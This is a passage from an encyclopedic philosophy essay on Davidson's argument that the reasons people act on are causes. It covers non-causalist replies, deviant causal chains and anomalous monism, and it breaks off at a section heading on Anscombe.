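# Davidson's challenge and non-causal accounts of acting for a reason

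## One action, two sufficient reasons

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to one, and how to explain what people do. One long dispute in the field concerns explanations that give a person's own reason for acting, such as "he shut the window because he wanted to keep warm". Causalists hold that this "because" is causal, much as it is in "the window broke because a stone hit it". On their view, the reason, or the person's having it, explains the action by causing it. Non-causalists deny that explanations of this kind are causal.

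The dispute took its modern form in 1963, when the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*. He opened by asking how a reason is related to an action when it explains the action by giving the agent's reason for doing it. Hieronymi (2011) has since returned to this question in *Reasons for Action*. Davidson answered that the relation is causal. His main argument was that a person can have two good reasons for doing something and act on only one of them.

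Suppose Alice goes to her office one morning. She wants to read her e-mail and believes she can do so there. She also wants to see her research assistant and believes he will be in. Either reason would have been enough for her to go. She goes only to read her e-mail, though she will be glad to run into the assistant.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, invented Alice for an argument about neural networks. In their version she goes to talk to her assistant, and the e-mail plays no part in why she goes. They tell the story in causal terms, calling the idle desire "causally inert", though it might have become active if the other had been missing. A non-causalist will accept the story but reject that wording. Both sides must be able to state and explain the plainer claim that, in this section's version, she went for the e-mail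 and not to see her assistant.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense holds that either desire alone might have moved Alice, or both together, and that there is a fact about which it was. They find the same pattern in reasoning, where a person may have grounds for a conclusion that she does not use. Inspector Clouseau has heard the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. From either belief, he could infer that the butler is lying. He may still draw the conclusion from the train alone, although he has known about the hotel for months.

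### Reasons to go and the reason she went

People use the word "reason" for several things, and Davidson's argument is hard to follow unless we distinguish them. Some reasons are facts that favour an action, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Suppose a colleague has left a cheque for Alice at the office and forgotten to tell her. The cheque is a reason for her to go to the office, but it cannot explain why she goes, because she doesn't know about it.

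A candidate reason is a reason that the agent has and that would make sense of the action, whether or not she acts on it. It need not be a good reason. If the mail server is down all day, e-mail gives Alice no good reason to go to the office, but her wish to check it and her mistaken belief that she can do so there would still make sense of her going. The operative reason is the candidate reason for which she acts. Alice has two candidate reasons for going to the office, but only the one about e-mail is operative.

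The operative reason must be linked to the action in some way that the other reason is not. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, calls this link the "reason selector"; it can also be called the "selecting relation". Davidson's challenge to anyone who denies that reasons are causes is to explain what this relation is, and so what makes one reason, rather than another the agent also had, the reason for which she acted.

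Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. Davidson officially took reasons to be mental states. On the rival view, a reason is *what* someone believes or wants, which is usually not mental. Glock (2014), in *Reasons for Action*, traces the deepest disagreement between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers to this view. Davidson's challenge arises on either view, because Alice has two reasons and acts on only one, whether those reasons are states of mind or considerations about the office.

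### The view that prevailed before 1963

Davidson called his position ancient and commonsensical, with some justification. According to Glock, causalism was the default view from Descartes to Mill and beyond. These philosophers took actions to be bodily movements caused by inner acts of the will, or "volitions". Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) and Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discredited the idea of volitions. They also revived the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey's older idea that natural scientists explain events, whereas historians and social scientists understand people.

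By the 1950s a generation of mostly British philosophers thought it was a mistake to look for causes when explaining actions by reasons. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Much of this work appeared in a series of monographs that Davidson later nicknamed the "small red books", among them A.I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961) and Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, finds the series more varied than Davidson suggested. R.S. Peters, for example, denied that an agent's own reasons are causes but accepted causal explanations of behaviour by motives and other factors.

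Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, lists the considerations that Wittgenstein's followers drew from him to argue that reasons could not be causes. People can state their own reasons with an authority that they lack about causes. Reasons, unlike causes, justify actions. A reason is also normally what a state of mind is about, which makes it an odd candidate for a cause.

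Davidson directed most of his criticism at another argument, which philosophers now call the logical-connection argument. It starts from the old idea that a cause and its effect are separate things, so that we can learn only from experience that one follows the other. Nobody could work out from the idea of striking a match alone that a flame will appear. Alice's desire and her action do not look separate in this way. One must mention reading e-mail to say which desire she has, and one mentions it again to say what she is doing as she crosses the car park. Anyone who knows what wanting is already knows that people tend to go and get what they want. Melden concluded that causal explanations were "wholly irrelevant to the understanding we seek" of human action.

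Davidson's reply depends on the difference between an event and the words used to refer to it. Speaks (2004) separates three versions of the argument in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, and the reply works a little differently against each.

According to one version of the non-causal argument, giving a reason redescribes the action ("she is going in to read her e-mail"), so there is only one event, and causation needs two. But a description of an event can mention a separate event that caused it. A dentist can redescribe a patient's pain as the event that the drilling caused, and the drilling and the pain are still two events.

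Another version is that reasons are logically related to actions, and logical relations cannot hold between cause and effect. But this logical relation is hard to find. Alice's wanting to read her e-mail does not entail that she goes anywhere, since she might want to read it and still stay in bed. Besides, entailment holds between statements, and her walk to the office is not one.

The remaining version holds that statements giving reasons are true by their meaning alone, whereas causal statements report what we have learned from experience. Davidson doubted that statements giving reasons are true by meaning alone. He also answered that whether a causal statement is true depends on which events it describes, while whether it is true by meaning depends on *how* it describes them. If a fire had a cause, we can know without investigating that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true.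 If that cause was a short circuit in the kitchen, "the short circuit in the kitchen caused the fire" reports the same causal relation, but we have to investigate to find out whether it is true. In the same way, a description of Alice's desire that mentions e-mail may be connected in meaning with a description of her action, and the desire may still cause the action.

Davidson's criticism of the argument that reasons cannot be causes seems right, but it leaves open whether they are causes. Sandis accepts the criticism but complains that Davidson rejected much else along with that argument, including a more promising positive account of how reasons bear on actions.

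Davidson also gave a weaker answer to the point about first-person authority. Alice can say why she is going to the office without studying her own behaviour. If her reason is a cause, she seems to know a causal fact without evidence. Davidson replied that people sometimes accept a causal claim without inductive evidence, so her reason could still be a cause even though she knows it in this way. Speaks grants this but observes that it does not explain how such knowledge is possible.

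### The argument from the two reasons

According to Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson*, Davidson came to the subject through Dan Bennett, a student whose dissertation he was supervising. Bennett had spent a year in England with Elizabeth Anscombe and Stuart Hampshire, both of whom Davidson later named among his opponents. While reading the dissertation, Davidson decided that nothing about explanations by reasons prevents them from being causal. He wrote the paper when he was invited to speak to the American Philosophical Association in 1963, and his view quickly became orthodoxy.

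Davidson's theory has two parts, which he labelled C1 and C2. *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (Kietzmann 2022) sets them out. A "pro-attitude" is any state of favouring something, such as a desire.

- C1: something is a primary reason why an agent did A, under a description d, only if it consists of a pro-attitude of hers towards actions that have a certain property, together with her belief that A, under that description, has the property.
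- C2: "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

The words "under a description" are there because people do many things at once and intend only some of them. In an example of Davidson's, someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He has a pro-attitude towards lighting the room and believes that turning on the light will do it, but he has no such attitude and belief about alerting burglars. So there is a primary reason for what he did under the description "turning on the light" and none under the description "alerting a burglar", although he moved his hand only once.

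Kietzmann remarks that many non-causalists can accept C1 and would add nothing to it. They would say that to give someone's reason is to show what she saw in the action, and that a suitable desire and belief show this. Alice's case shows why C1 is not enough. She wants to read her e-mail and believes that going to the office will let her. She also wants to see her assistant and believes that going to the office will let her do that too. Both desire-belief pairs have the make-up that C1 requires, and both show something attractive in the trip, so C1 alone doesn't distinguish between them.

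For Davidson the missing element was that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason". His example is a man who exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks that exercise will achieve this. All of that could be true of a man who exercises only out of habit. Davidson said that one has to add C2 to turn the "and" into a "because". The example also shows that the problem does not strictly need two reasons, though Alice's rival reason makes it easier to see. Queloz states the problem with one reason. Someone who has a reason to do something, and does it, may or may not do it for that reason.

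Applied to her, the argument runs as follows.

1. Alice has two candidate reasons for going to the office, and she goes for the e-mail and not to see her assistant.
2. So some relation holds between the e-mail reason and her going that does not hold between the other reason and her going.
3. That relation cannot be that the reason makes sense of her going, because both reasons do.
4. If the e-mail reason caused her to go and the other reason did not, that would account for the difference.
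5. No other account of the difference is as good.
6. So, probably, the e-mail reason caused her to go, and that is what made it the reason for which she went.

What holds for Alice should hold for anyone who acts for a reason, and that gives C2.

The step to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation. A detective reasons this way when she infers that the gardener is guilty because his guilt explains the footprints better than any other story she can think of. Such an inference can be good, but unlike a proof, it could be defeated by a better explanation. Davidson himself said his case held only "failing a satisfactory alternative". Kietzmann concludes that the argument is no more than a challenge, though for decades most philosophers thought that nobody had met it.

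Someone might instead doubt premise 1, since perhaps there is sometimes no fact about which of two reasons a person acted on. Queloz allows that an agent could be so changeable that no answer would be true of her. He adds that Davidson's own views lead to the same result, since Davidson thought that attributing attitudes to people at all requires finding them largely consistent. But it would be hard to accept this about everyone who has two reasons. When Alice's assistant says "how nice of you to come in to see me" and she lets it pass, she is letting him believe something false, and without premise 1 it is hard to say what that false belief is.

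So the argument depends mostly on premise 5. Davidson knew of rival accounts, on which a reason explains an action by describing it more fully, or by putting it in a context or a pattern. In Alice's case this seems to repeat premise 3, since her wish to see the assistant also supplies a context in which the trip makes sense. Adding to the context that she went *because* of the e-mail would use the word that needed explaining without explaining it, and the notion of justification would become, as Davidson put it, "as dark as the notion of reason". A successful rival therefore has to distinguish the two reasons without relying on that "because".

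As Speaks emphasises, C1 and C2 state only necessary conditions, because a desire and belief can cause the matching movement by a freakish route (a "deviant causal chain") without the agent's acting on them. To give a full account, the causalist too would have to specify which routes count.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* raises a different objection to premise 5. To explain why only one of Alice's two desires caused her to go, the objection runs, the causalist has to add that it was motivationally stronger. But non-causalists can also say that some reasons are stronger than others, so causation gives Davidson no advantage. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks the word "cause" is a complete explanation. Yet an appeal to strength would not be enough by itself to supply the missing relation that selects the reason she acted on. Strength may well explain why she acted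 on the desire involving e-mail, but it is less clear that being the reason she acted on *consists* in being the stronger one, since an absent-minded person can apparently act on the weaker of two wishes. And if "stronger" just means "the one she acted on", strength can't explain why she acted on that one.

Kietzmann reads C2 as a claim about causal explanation rather than causal relations. For Davidson, causal relations hold between events, however anyone describes them. Causal explanations can also cite things that aren't events. We can causally explain why the sugar dissolved by saying that it was soluble and somebody put it in coffee, though solubility is a disposition. Alice's desire to read her e-mail resembles the sugar's solubility. She may have had the desire for days, and that morning something happened, such as her coming to believe that she could read her e-mail at the office.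 On Davidson's theory, if the desire causally explains the trip, then some event associated with the desire caused the trip, and a strict law covers the two events under some description, even if nobody knows the law or can identify the event.

The looser reading makes C2 easier to believe and allows a compromise. Glock notes that one can deny that reasons are causes and still hold that explanations by reasons refer to causes associated with them. Queloz reaches roughly this position. But the looser reading gives C2 no independent support. Kietzmann can find no reason to believe that every such explanation involves a causing event except that Davidson's theory requires one, and the case for that part of the theory is the argument about the two reasons.

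### Telling which reason it was

Queloz divides Davidson's challenge into two. The epistemic challenge is to say how we tell which reason someone acted on, and the metaphysical challenge is to say what makes that the reason they acted on.

Suppose the assistant wonders why Alice comes in. He can ask her, watch whether she goes straight to her screen, and check whether she comes in on days when he is away. He can also consider which reasons have mattered to her before and whether she tends to pretend. People are fairly good at using this ordinary evidence, and they don't need a view about causation to do so. A causalist would investigate in the same way. The claim that the operative reason is the one that caused the action gives the assistant no new method for finding out which reason it was.

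Davidson's 1963 argument concerns the metaphysical challenge. A doctor can tell that a patient has a fever by reading a thermometer, but the reading doesn't make the patient feverish. Likewise, Alice's saying "I came for the e-mail" may be excellent evidence without being what made the e-mail her reason. She could be lying, or she could be fonder of the assistant than she admits to herself. So a non-causalist who only lists the ways we find out people's reasons has not yet answered Davidson. He must also argue that Alice's having acted for that reason consists in some of the facts we use as evidence, such as what she would sincerely say or how the trip fits with the rest of her conduct. Queloz defends a version of this position on Wittgenstein's behalf.

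Queloz considers whether Davidson can insist on the distinction, given Davidson's view that the best guide to the nature of the mind is the way we interpret one another. Queloz concludes that Davidson can, because even on that view, how we know that someone is in a state of mind is a different question from what it is to be in that state.

### What the case could prove about causes

Capraru finds three separate claims in the view Davidson was defending, which is summed up by the slogan "reasons are causes." Basic causalism is the claim that the reasons for which people act cause their actions. Essential causalism is the claim that causation is the relation that selects the operative reason, so the e-mail is Alice's operative reason *in virtue of* causing her to go. Conceptual causalism is the claim that our concept of acting for a reason includes the idea of a cause.

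Basic causalism could be true while essential causalism is false. Suppose the e-mail is Alice's reason because she goes *in order to* read it, and this fact about her purpose is not a fact about causes. Suppose also that whenever people do something in order to get what they want, wanting it causes them to act. Then operative reasons would always cause actions, but causing actions would not be what makes them operative. George Wilson, a leading non-causalist, left open a similar position. According to Capraru, he hinted that basic causalism might be right, and he aimed most of his criticism at the conceptual claim.

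Essential causalism does not entail conceptual causalism. Water is essentially H2O, yet people had the concept of water for thousands of years without any idea of hydrogen. Similarly, acting for a reason might turn out to involve causation even if people can understand the sentence "she went for the e-mail" without thinking of causes. A causal concept also does not guarantee that anything fits it, since the concept of a witch includes the power to do harm by magic and there are no witches.

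The two-reasons case bears most directly on essential causalism, because a selecting relation has to account for the difference between Alice's reasons. If premise 5 is true, the case supports the claim that causing the action is what makes a reason operative. That claim entails basic causalism, since a reason can be operative in virtue of causing an action only if it causes that action.

It is harder to support conceptual causalism with this case. Davidson held the view; he wrote that "a reason is a rational cause". He could point out that ordinary speakers easily separate Alice's two reasons, and that they use the word "because" to do it. But they also say that she went "in order to" read her e-mail, which separates the reasons just as well and does not sound causal. A conceptual causalist would have to show that people who grasp the contrast between the reasons thereby grasp a contrast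 between causes. People who grasp it need not have in mind the best explanation of what makes the e-mail her reason.

If premise 5 is false because some non-causal relation can select the reason, Davidson loses his ground for essential causalism, but reasons may still cause actions. Capraru thinks this is the actual situation, since he finds the non-causal answers given by Wilson, Carl Ginet and Scott Sehon plausible. He defends basic causalism on different grounds, arguing that people do what they have reason to do so regularly that it would be a staggering coincidence if their reasons had no influence on their actions. This regularity is real and needs some explanation, but by itself it would not identify the e-mail as the reason Alice acted on, since both of her reasons would have led one to expect her at the office that morning.

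## The causal answer and its difficulties

Alice's desire to read her e-mail can explain her trip in the way that solubility explains why sugar dissolves, provided that something also happened that morning to make her act on the desire. Davidson (2001) illustrates this with an example from Melden. A driver raises his arm to signal a turn. He has wanted to arrive safely since he set off, so this desire alone doesn't explain why his arm goes up now. But he also notices the turn coming up, and noticing is an event. Davidson compares cases where nobody can identify such an event to a bridge that collapses because of a structural defect. Something else must also have happened to bring the bridge down that day, even if nobody ever finds out what it was.

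Davidson also had to explain how a desire can cause an action when there is no law that people with the desire will act on it. He relied on the difference between causal relations and causal explanations. Suppose a hurricane causes a catastrophe. One newspaper reports the hurricane on page 5 on Tuesday, and another reports the catastrophe on page 13 on Wednesday. It is true that the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but this doesn't explain the catastrophe, because explanation, unlike the causal relation, depends on how we describe the events.

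Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 of one newspaper with events reported on page 13 of another. Davidson thought it "only slightly less ridiculous" to look for a law relating hurricanes to catastrophes. A law that allowed precise predictions would use other terms, perhaps air pressure and wind speed. Similarly, "she wanted to read her e-mail" can explain Alice's trip even if the relevant law refers only to nerve cells.

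Davidson's comparison of desires with solubility might make explanations by reasons look empty. If we say that sugar dissolved because it was soluble, we say little more than that it dissolved because it tends to dissolve. Davidson replied that a single test defines solubility, whereas a desire has many signs. Alice's desire also shows when she checks her phone at breakfast and when she is annoyed that her train is late. So if we cite her desire, our claim could be false even though she went to the office.

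### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1963 Davidson denied that an intention is a state of any kind. He held that saying Alice went with the intention of reading her e-mail just describes her going in terms of her reason. By 1978 he had changed his mind, because people can intend things they never begin to do. Someone may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer, and it is hard to deny that he is in some state of mind about it. Davidson then argued that the same state is present in ordinary action. A person who has written the "a" of "action" intends to write the other letters, much as he did before he started.

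Later causalists such as Alfred Mele, John Bishop and Kieran Setiya hold that intentions come between reasons and movements. Alice may want both to go to the office and to stay in bed. She settles the matter by forming an intention to go, and that intention keeps her walking when it starts to rain. Michael Smith stays closer to Davidson's original pair of desire and belief, but he adds that the agent must exercise a capacity to put the two together. Something like this is needed because, as Davidson had noticed, a person can want something, know how to get it, and never connect the two.

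Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, states the core of these theories as two principles.

- An event involving someone's body is an intentional action only if her mental states rationalize it and cause it by a non-deviant route.
- Her reasons for the action are the mental states that do both, or depend on those states.

To "rationalize" an action here is to make sense of it, roughly as C1 requires, not to invent an excuse for it. The action need not make very good sense. Asarnow accepts, for example, that a thirsty man who tries to put a coin into a pencil sharpener is acting intentionally.

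Asarnow defends the rationalizing requirement with a case that is the reverse of Alice's. Someone walks to the library to borrow a book and keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. There is only one walk, and both desires help to cause it. But her wish to avoid the ice is her reason for walking on the sunny side, not for going to the library. Causation cannot explain this difference if it relates events regardless of how we describe them. Counting her going to the library and her walking on the sunny side as two events doesn't help, because they would still have the same causes. The difference is that avoiding ice makes sense of the walk described as walking on the sunny side, but not described as going to the library.

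In Alice's case, both desires make sense of the trip under the same description, and the causalist uses causation to choose between them. So in this version of causalism, causation is only part of the selecting relation. It determines which reason the agent acted for when two reasons make equally good sense of the same action.

### Causing is not enough

In *Freedom to Act* (1973), Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his hand loosens. They give him a reason to loosen his hold, and they cause him to loosen it, but he doesn't do it intentionally or for that reason.

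Something similar could happen to Alice. Suppose the thought of seeing her assistant cheers her up, and she would otherwise have stayed in bed. She gets up and goes to the office to read her e-mail. Her desire to see the assistant makes sense of the trip and helped to cause it, but she doesn't go in order to see him. Unless causalists can exclude this causal route, they must count the desire among her operative reasons. So deviant causal chains bring back the problem of the two reasons within the theory Davidson offered to solve it.

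In the climber's case the causal chain goes wrong before the movement begins, but it can also go wrong afterwards. Davidson credits Daniel Bennett with the example of a man who shoots at someone he wants to kill. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his victim intentionally.

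David Armstrong proposed that the events must follow, at least roughly, the course of the agent's practical reasoning. This correctly rules out the gunman's case, since he expected the bullet to enter his victim's body and had no thought of pigs, but it leaves open how rough the match may be. A gunman who aims at the heart and hits the head has surely killed intentionally. Davidson was not sure whether anyone could overcome this difficulty. He thought the climber's case was worse, since the climber's hand opened and rid him of the weight, just as in any plan he might have made.

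### The search for the right route

A natural reply is that the climber never decided to let go. Requiring an intention excludes the case as Davidson told it, but not a version in which the climber forms the intention to let go and this horrifies him so much that his hand opens before he can carry it out.

Barry (2009) gives a gentler case of the same kind in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*. Robyn wants her cat off the windowsill and intends to wave her hand at it. She then thinks about how violently the cat lashes out, and her hand begins to shake. The cat sees this and leaps off the sill. Robyn's intention caused her hand to move and the cat to leave, but she didn't move the cat intentionally.

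Myles Brand and Mele, among others, have explored the idea that an intention must cause the movement directly. This would exclude the climber's case, because his panic comes between his intention and the opening of his hand. But every intention reaches the muscles through events in the nerves, so "directly" can't mean that nothing comes between. Perhaps it means that no other state of mind comes between. But if forming the intention set off a spasm in the part of the climber's brain that controls his hand, no other state of mind would come between, and he still wouldn't have let go intentionally.

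An action can be intentional even when panic causes it. A climber might want to drop the man on his rope but find that his fingers have locked in the cold. If he knows that panic would open them and deliberately frightens himself, he drops the man intentionally, by means of panic.

The climbers who panic or have a spasm against their will lack control over what their hands are doing. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that action is movement under the agent's guidance, and some causalists have adapted this idea by requiring the intention to keep guiding the movement until it is complete. Setiya answers the problem of deviance with an account of guidance, which *Acting for a Reason* (Browne 2018) examines from a Wittgensteinian point of view. Someone who lets go of a rope in the ordinary way shakes it free if it catches on her glove, and tightens her grip if she changes her mind. The unnerved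 climber does neither. The climber who frightens himself is different, since he guides his behaviour until the panic takes over, and the rest goes to plan.

Frankfurt himself thought that guidance counted against causal theories. In his example, a driver coasts downhill, so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never touches the pedals or adjusts the wheel. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to intervene. So guidance cannot be a series of corrections that an intention causes. A causalist can reply that guidance is a mechanism that *would* correct the movement if it went wrong. But some intentional movements, such as snapping one's fingers, are over too quickly for any mechanism to correct them.

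Barry tries to explain guidance by what people intend. On a common view, someone who intends to let go intends their letting go to happen partly because of that very intention. Barry argues that events in deviant cases don't fit what the agent intends. But the climber's hand does open partly because of his intention to open it. This event fails to fit his intention only if "because" already means "in the way that people carry out their intentions", which is what the causalist has to explain.

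A more promising requirement, proposed by Christopher Peacocke and later by Bishop, is sensitivity: the movement must depend in detail on what the agent intends. If an ordinary climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, or to release only two fingers, he would have done so. Panic depends on how alarming the climber's intention is, not on its details, so it opens the hand in much the same way whatever he intends. Sensitivity also handles the case of snapping one's fingers, since a person who intends to do it twice, or with the other hand, does that instead.

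This proposal also faces difficult cases. Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads another person's intentions from his brain and decides to produce the matching movements by stimulating his nerves. The movements depend on the intentions in every detail, but the person seems not to be acting, because someone else's decisions come between his intentions and his movements. To exclude this case, Bishop added the condition that if signals about how the movement is going return to anyone's mind, they must return to the agent's. A different difficulty arises for a climber with a numb hand, who may be able only to grip or let go. His hand is hardly sensitive to the details of any intention, yet he can let go intentionally. So the sensitivity required has to be relative to what the agent can do, and it is hard to say how much is enough.

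These repairs all concern the link between intention and movement, but Alice's cheerfulness affects the earlier link between her reasons and her intention to go. Davidson saw that a causalist would have to explain both links. If the climber's belief and desire first made him want to loosen his hold, we could still ask how they caused that further desire.

We can extend the idea of sensitivity to the earlier link. If Alice learns on the way that she can read her e-mail only in the library today, she turns towards the library. If she learns instead that her assistant is in the library, she carries on to the office. Her desire to see him cheered her up and got her out of bed, but only her desire to read her e-mail influences where she goes. This difference seems close to the difference between a reason that only helps to cause an action and the reason for which someone acts. The test is not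 perfect, because Alice might decide to go and see the assistant after all if all the e-mail were lost. The causalist must therefore distinguish the desire that actually influences where she goes from one that would do so in other circumstances.

### Whether the phrase "in the right way" is circular

By 1978 Davidson held that someone acts with a certain intention if attitudes that rationalize the action cause it "in the right way". He called this account incomplete and unsatisfactory. In 1963 he had believed it was possible to define the right way without circularity, but in 1973 he said he despaired of spelling it out.

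George Wilson thought the causalists' troubles pointed to "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction". Barry replies that causalism and reduction are different projects, because one can hold that explanations by reasons are causal without claiming that acting for a reason can be defined in terms that don't involve purposes.

Ferrero, in *Intention*, suggests that Davidson's own view made the failure predictable. Whether a causal chain is deviant is a question about psychology and rationality, which Davidson did not think could be reduced to causal laws. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, also defends Davidson's "defeatism" and finds "a valuable insight" in it.

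A comparison with perception supports this defence. To see a candle, a person must have an experience that the candle causes, but again the candle must cause it in the right way. If the candle's heat triggers a device that makes him hallucinate a candle, he doesn't see the real one. The right way is hard to define here too, but few people conclude that seeing has nothing to do with causation. We can point to ordinary cases of seeing, and physiologists can find out what happens in them. A causalist can treat acting for a reason in the same way.

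This reply protects the claim that operative reasons are causes, but it weakens Davidson's argument for it. He objected that his rivals left the "because" in explanations by reasons unexplained. If "in the right way" means "in the way characteristic of acting for a reason", then the causalist relies on the very notion that needed explaining. Davidson may be correct that the e-mail reason caused Alice to go, but he has less ground for claiming that his account of what makes it operative is better than any rival account. To keep that advantage, he needs something like the idea that one desire steers her and the other does not.

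Barry argues that non-causalists have the same problem. Robyn's goal is to move the cat, and he thinks this goal explains her hand's movement even though she doesn't act intentionally. He concludes that a goal must also explain the movement in the right way. But Barry assumes that if an intention causes a movement, the agent's goal explains the movement. A non-causalist will deny this, since Robyn's hand was not shaking *in order to* move the cat. The non-causalist still has to say what it is for a movement to have a goal, which may be as hard as saying what the right causal route is.

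### Whether it matters what a reason is about

The appeal to sensitivity requires that what people want and intend makes a difference to what their bodies do. Bill Brewer uses the climber to make a similar point. The climber's belief and desire cause his hand to loosen and also give him a reason to loosen it. But the fact that they give him a reason plays no part in how they cause it. In Brewer's words, "The reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant." When someone acts for a reason, the relation ought to be causally relevant, but several critics have argued that it never is on Davidson's theory of the mind.

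Davidson presented that theory, anomalous monism, in *Mental Events* (1970). His argument has four steps.

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes. Alice's decision to leave, for example, causes her legs to move.
2. When one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them under some description. A strict law has no exceptions and no clause such as "other things being equal".
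3. There are no strict laws about events under their mental descriptions.
4. So a mental event that causes a physical event must also have a physical description, under which it falls under a law. It is therefore a physical event.

The theory is a monism because it counts mental events as physical events. Davidson called it anomalous because he used "anomaly" to mean failure to fall under a law, and on this theory there are no strict laws about deciding, noticing or wanting as such.

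Davidson mainly assumed the first two steps and argued for the third. A belief cannot be defined in purely behavioural terms, because whatever we add to the definition, it still needs a further mental condition. For example, if a man makes the sound "yes" when someone asks him whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes there is only if he understands English and means to answer the question, and both of these conditions are mental. Davidson concluded that we can attribute beliefs and desires to someone only as parts of a whole that makes reasonable sense, and that physics has no counterpart to this requirement.

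Murray writes in *Is Davidson's Theory of Action Consistent?* (1995) that the theory "generated a small industry of criticism" from Ted Honderich, Ernest Sosa, Jaegwon Kim and others. They objected that if events are causes only under physical laws, their mental properties seem to make no causal difference. In Sosa's example, a gun goes off with a loud noise and the shot kills someone. If the noise and the shot are the same event, then a loud noise caused the death, but its loudness was irrelevant, since a silencer would not have saved the victim. The critics think that on Davidson's theory, Alice's desire causes her to go to the office in the way that the loud noise causes the death, and that the desire's being about e-mail is as irrelevant as the loudness.

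Kim argued that if Davidson were right, one could redistribute mental properties among events however one liked, or remove them altogether, without changing any causal relation. This would be a serious problem for the causal answer to Davidson's challenge. One of the events associated with Alice's desires might still cause the trip while the other did not, but what the desires were about would have no bearing on which one did. The same would be true of every action, which would in that respect be like the climber's loosening of his hold.

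One argument for the charge is weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, Honderich reasons that because an event needs physical properties to stand in causal relations, it does so only in virtue of those properties. But a condition can be necessary without being responsible for the result. A runner must register for a race to win it, but registering doesn't make her faster than the others. The critics have to show that mental properties have no causal role, not merely that physical properties are indispensable.

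Davidson replied to his critics in *Thinking Causes* (1993). He objected to saying that an event causes something "as mental" or "as physical". In his view, events cause other events, and how we describe them doesn't affect what they cause. It therefore makes no more sense to attribute an event's effects to its physical properties than to its mental ones. A dissertation from the same year, *Anomalous Monism and the Causal Efficacy of the Mental* (1993), also argues that the mental is no less causally effective than the physical on Davidson's theory.

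But someone can agree that the loud noise caused the death and still ask which of its features mattered. Kim and Brian McLaughlin pointed out that this question is compatible with Davidson's view of causal relations. Davidson also needs an answer to it, because he distinguishes causal relations from causal explanations. In his example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of a newspaper causes a catastrophe. The fact that the event was a hurricane helps explain the catastrophe, but the fact that it was reported on page 5 does not. The critics are asking whether the fact that a desire is about e-mail helps explain the action in the same way, or is as irrelevant as the page number.

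Davidson also appealed to supervenience, a form of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* defines it for his theory as the claim that if two events share all their physical properties, they share all their mental properties. So what Alice wants couldn't change without a physical change, which might affect where she goes. This answers Kim's point about redistributing mental properties, but it doesn't show that those properties are causally relevant. The loudness of the shot depends on physical facts too. With less powder in the cartridge, the shot would have been quieter and the victim might have lived, even though the loudness didn't kill him.

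Philosophers also dispute how strong the dependence has to be. McLaughlin (2015) examines a dilemma that philosophers often attribute to Kim. If supervenience rules out mental differences without physical differences only in the actual world, it doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical. If it also holds across possible worlds, it seems to bring back the laws that the third step denies. McLaughlin argues that this is a false dilemma, but thinks a related one is a serious and unresolved problem for anomalous monism.

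Davidson's best reply depends on rough generalizations. Fragile windows tend to break when something hits them hard, and this supports the claim that a stone broke the window, though nobody can turn it into a strict law. Similarly, people who want something tend to do what they think will get it. What a desire is about matters to this generalization, as fragility matters to the one about windows. A causalist can also reject the second step and hold that rough generalizations are enough for causation, which would make anomalous monism unnecessary. But both of Alice's desires fit the generalization about desires, so although it suggests that what a desire is about *can* matter to what someone does, it doesn't show which of hers mattered that morning.

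### Finding the cause

Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reason explanations causal does not tell us how we determine the reasons for which we act. Anomalous monism makes this objection more pressing. We can see a stone hit a window before we decide whether it broke the window. But nobody knows the strict law that is supposed to cover Alice's trip, or could identify in physical terms the event that caused it. We use the ordinary evidence about her reasons to identify the cause as her wanting to read her e-mail.

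Davidson brought in causation to explain what he called the "mysterious connection" between reasons and actions. Hutto also objects that anomalous monism is stable only on a reading that makes it unfit to explain that connection. This may be because, if causation relates two events however anyone describes them, it doesn't depend on one of them being a *reason* for the other. The causalist then has to explain that part of the connection in some other way, as Asarnow does with his second requirement.

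Hutto's first objection concerns how we identify the operative reason. Davidson's argument was about what makes it operative, and on that question causalism has an advantage that doesn't depend on anomalous monism. In one of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. The man would rather believe that he acted from kindness, and he may be wrong. Causalism easily explains how he could be sincere but mistaken, because it takes the operative reason to be the one that caused him to act. His mistake is harder to explain if people know their own reasons just by acting on them.

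## Anscombe and the reason an agent knows in acting

Elizabeth Anscombe (1919–2001), a student and translator of Wittgenstein, thought that people normally know their reasons just by acting on them. If someone stops Alice in the car park and asks why she is going to the office, she can answer "to read my e-mail" without first investigating what made her set off. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the basis of the most important rival to causal theories of action. She wrote about it in *Intention* (1957), six years before Davidson's paper, so the book doesn't answer his challenge, but Kietzmann has since drawn an answer from it.

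### The question "Why?"

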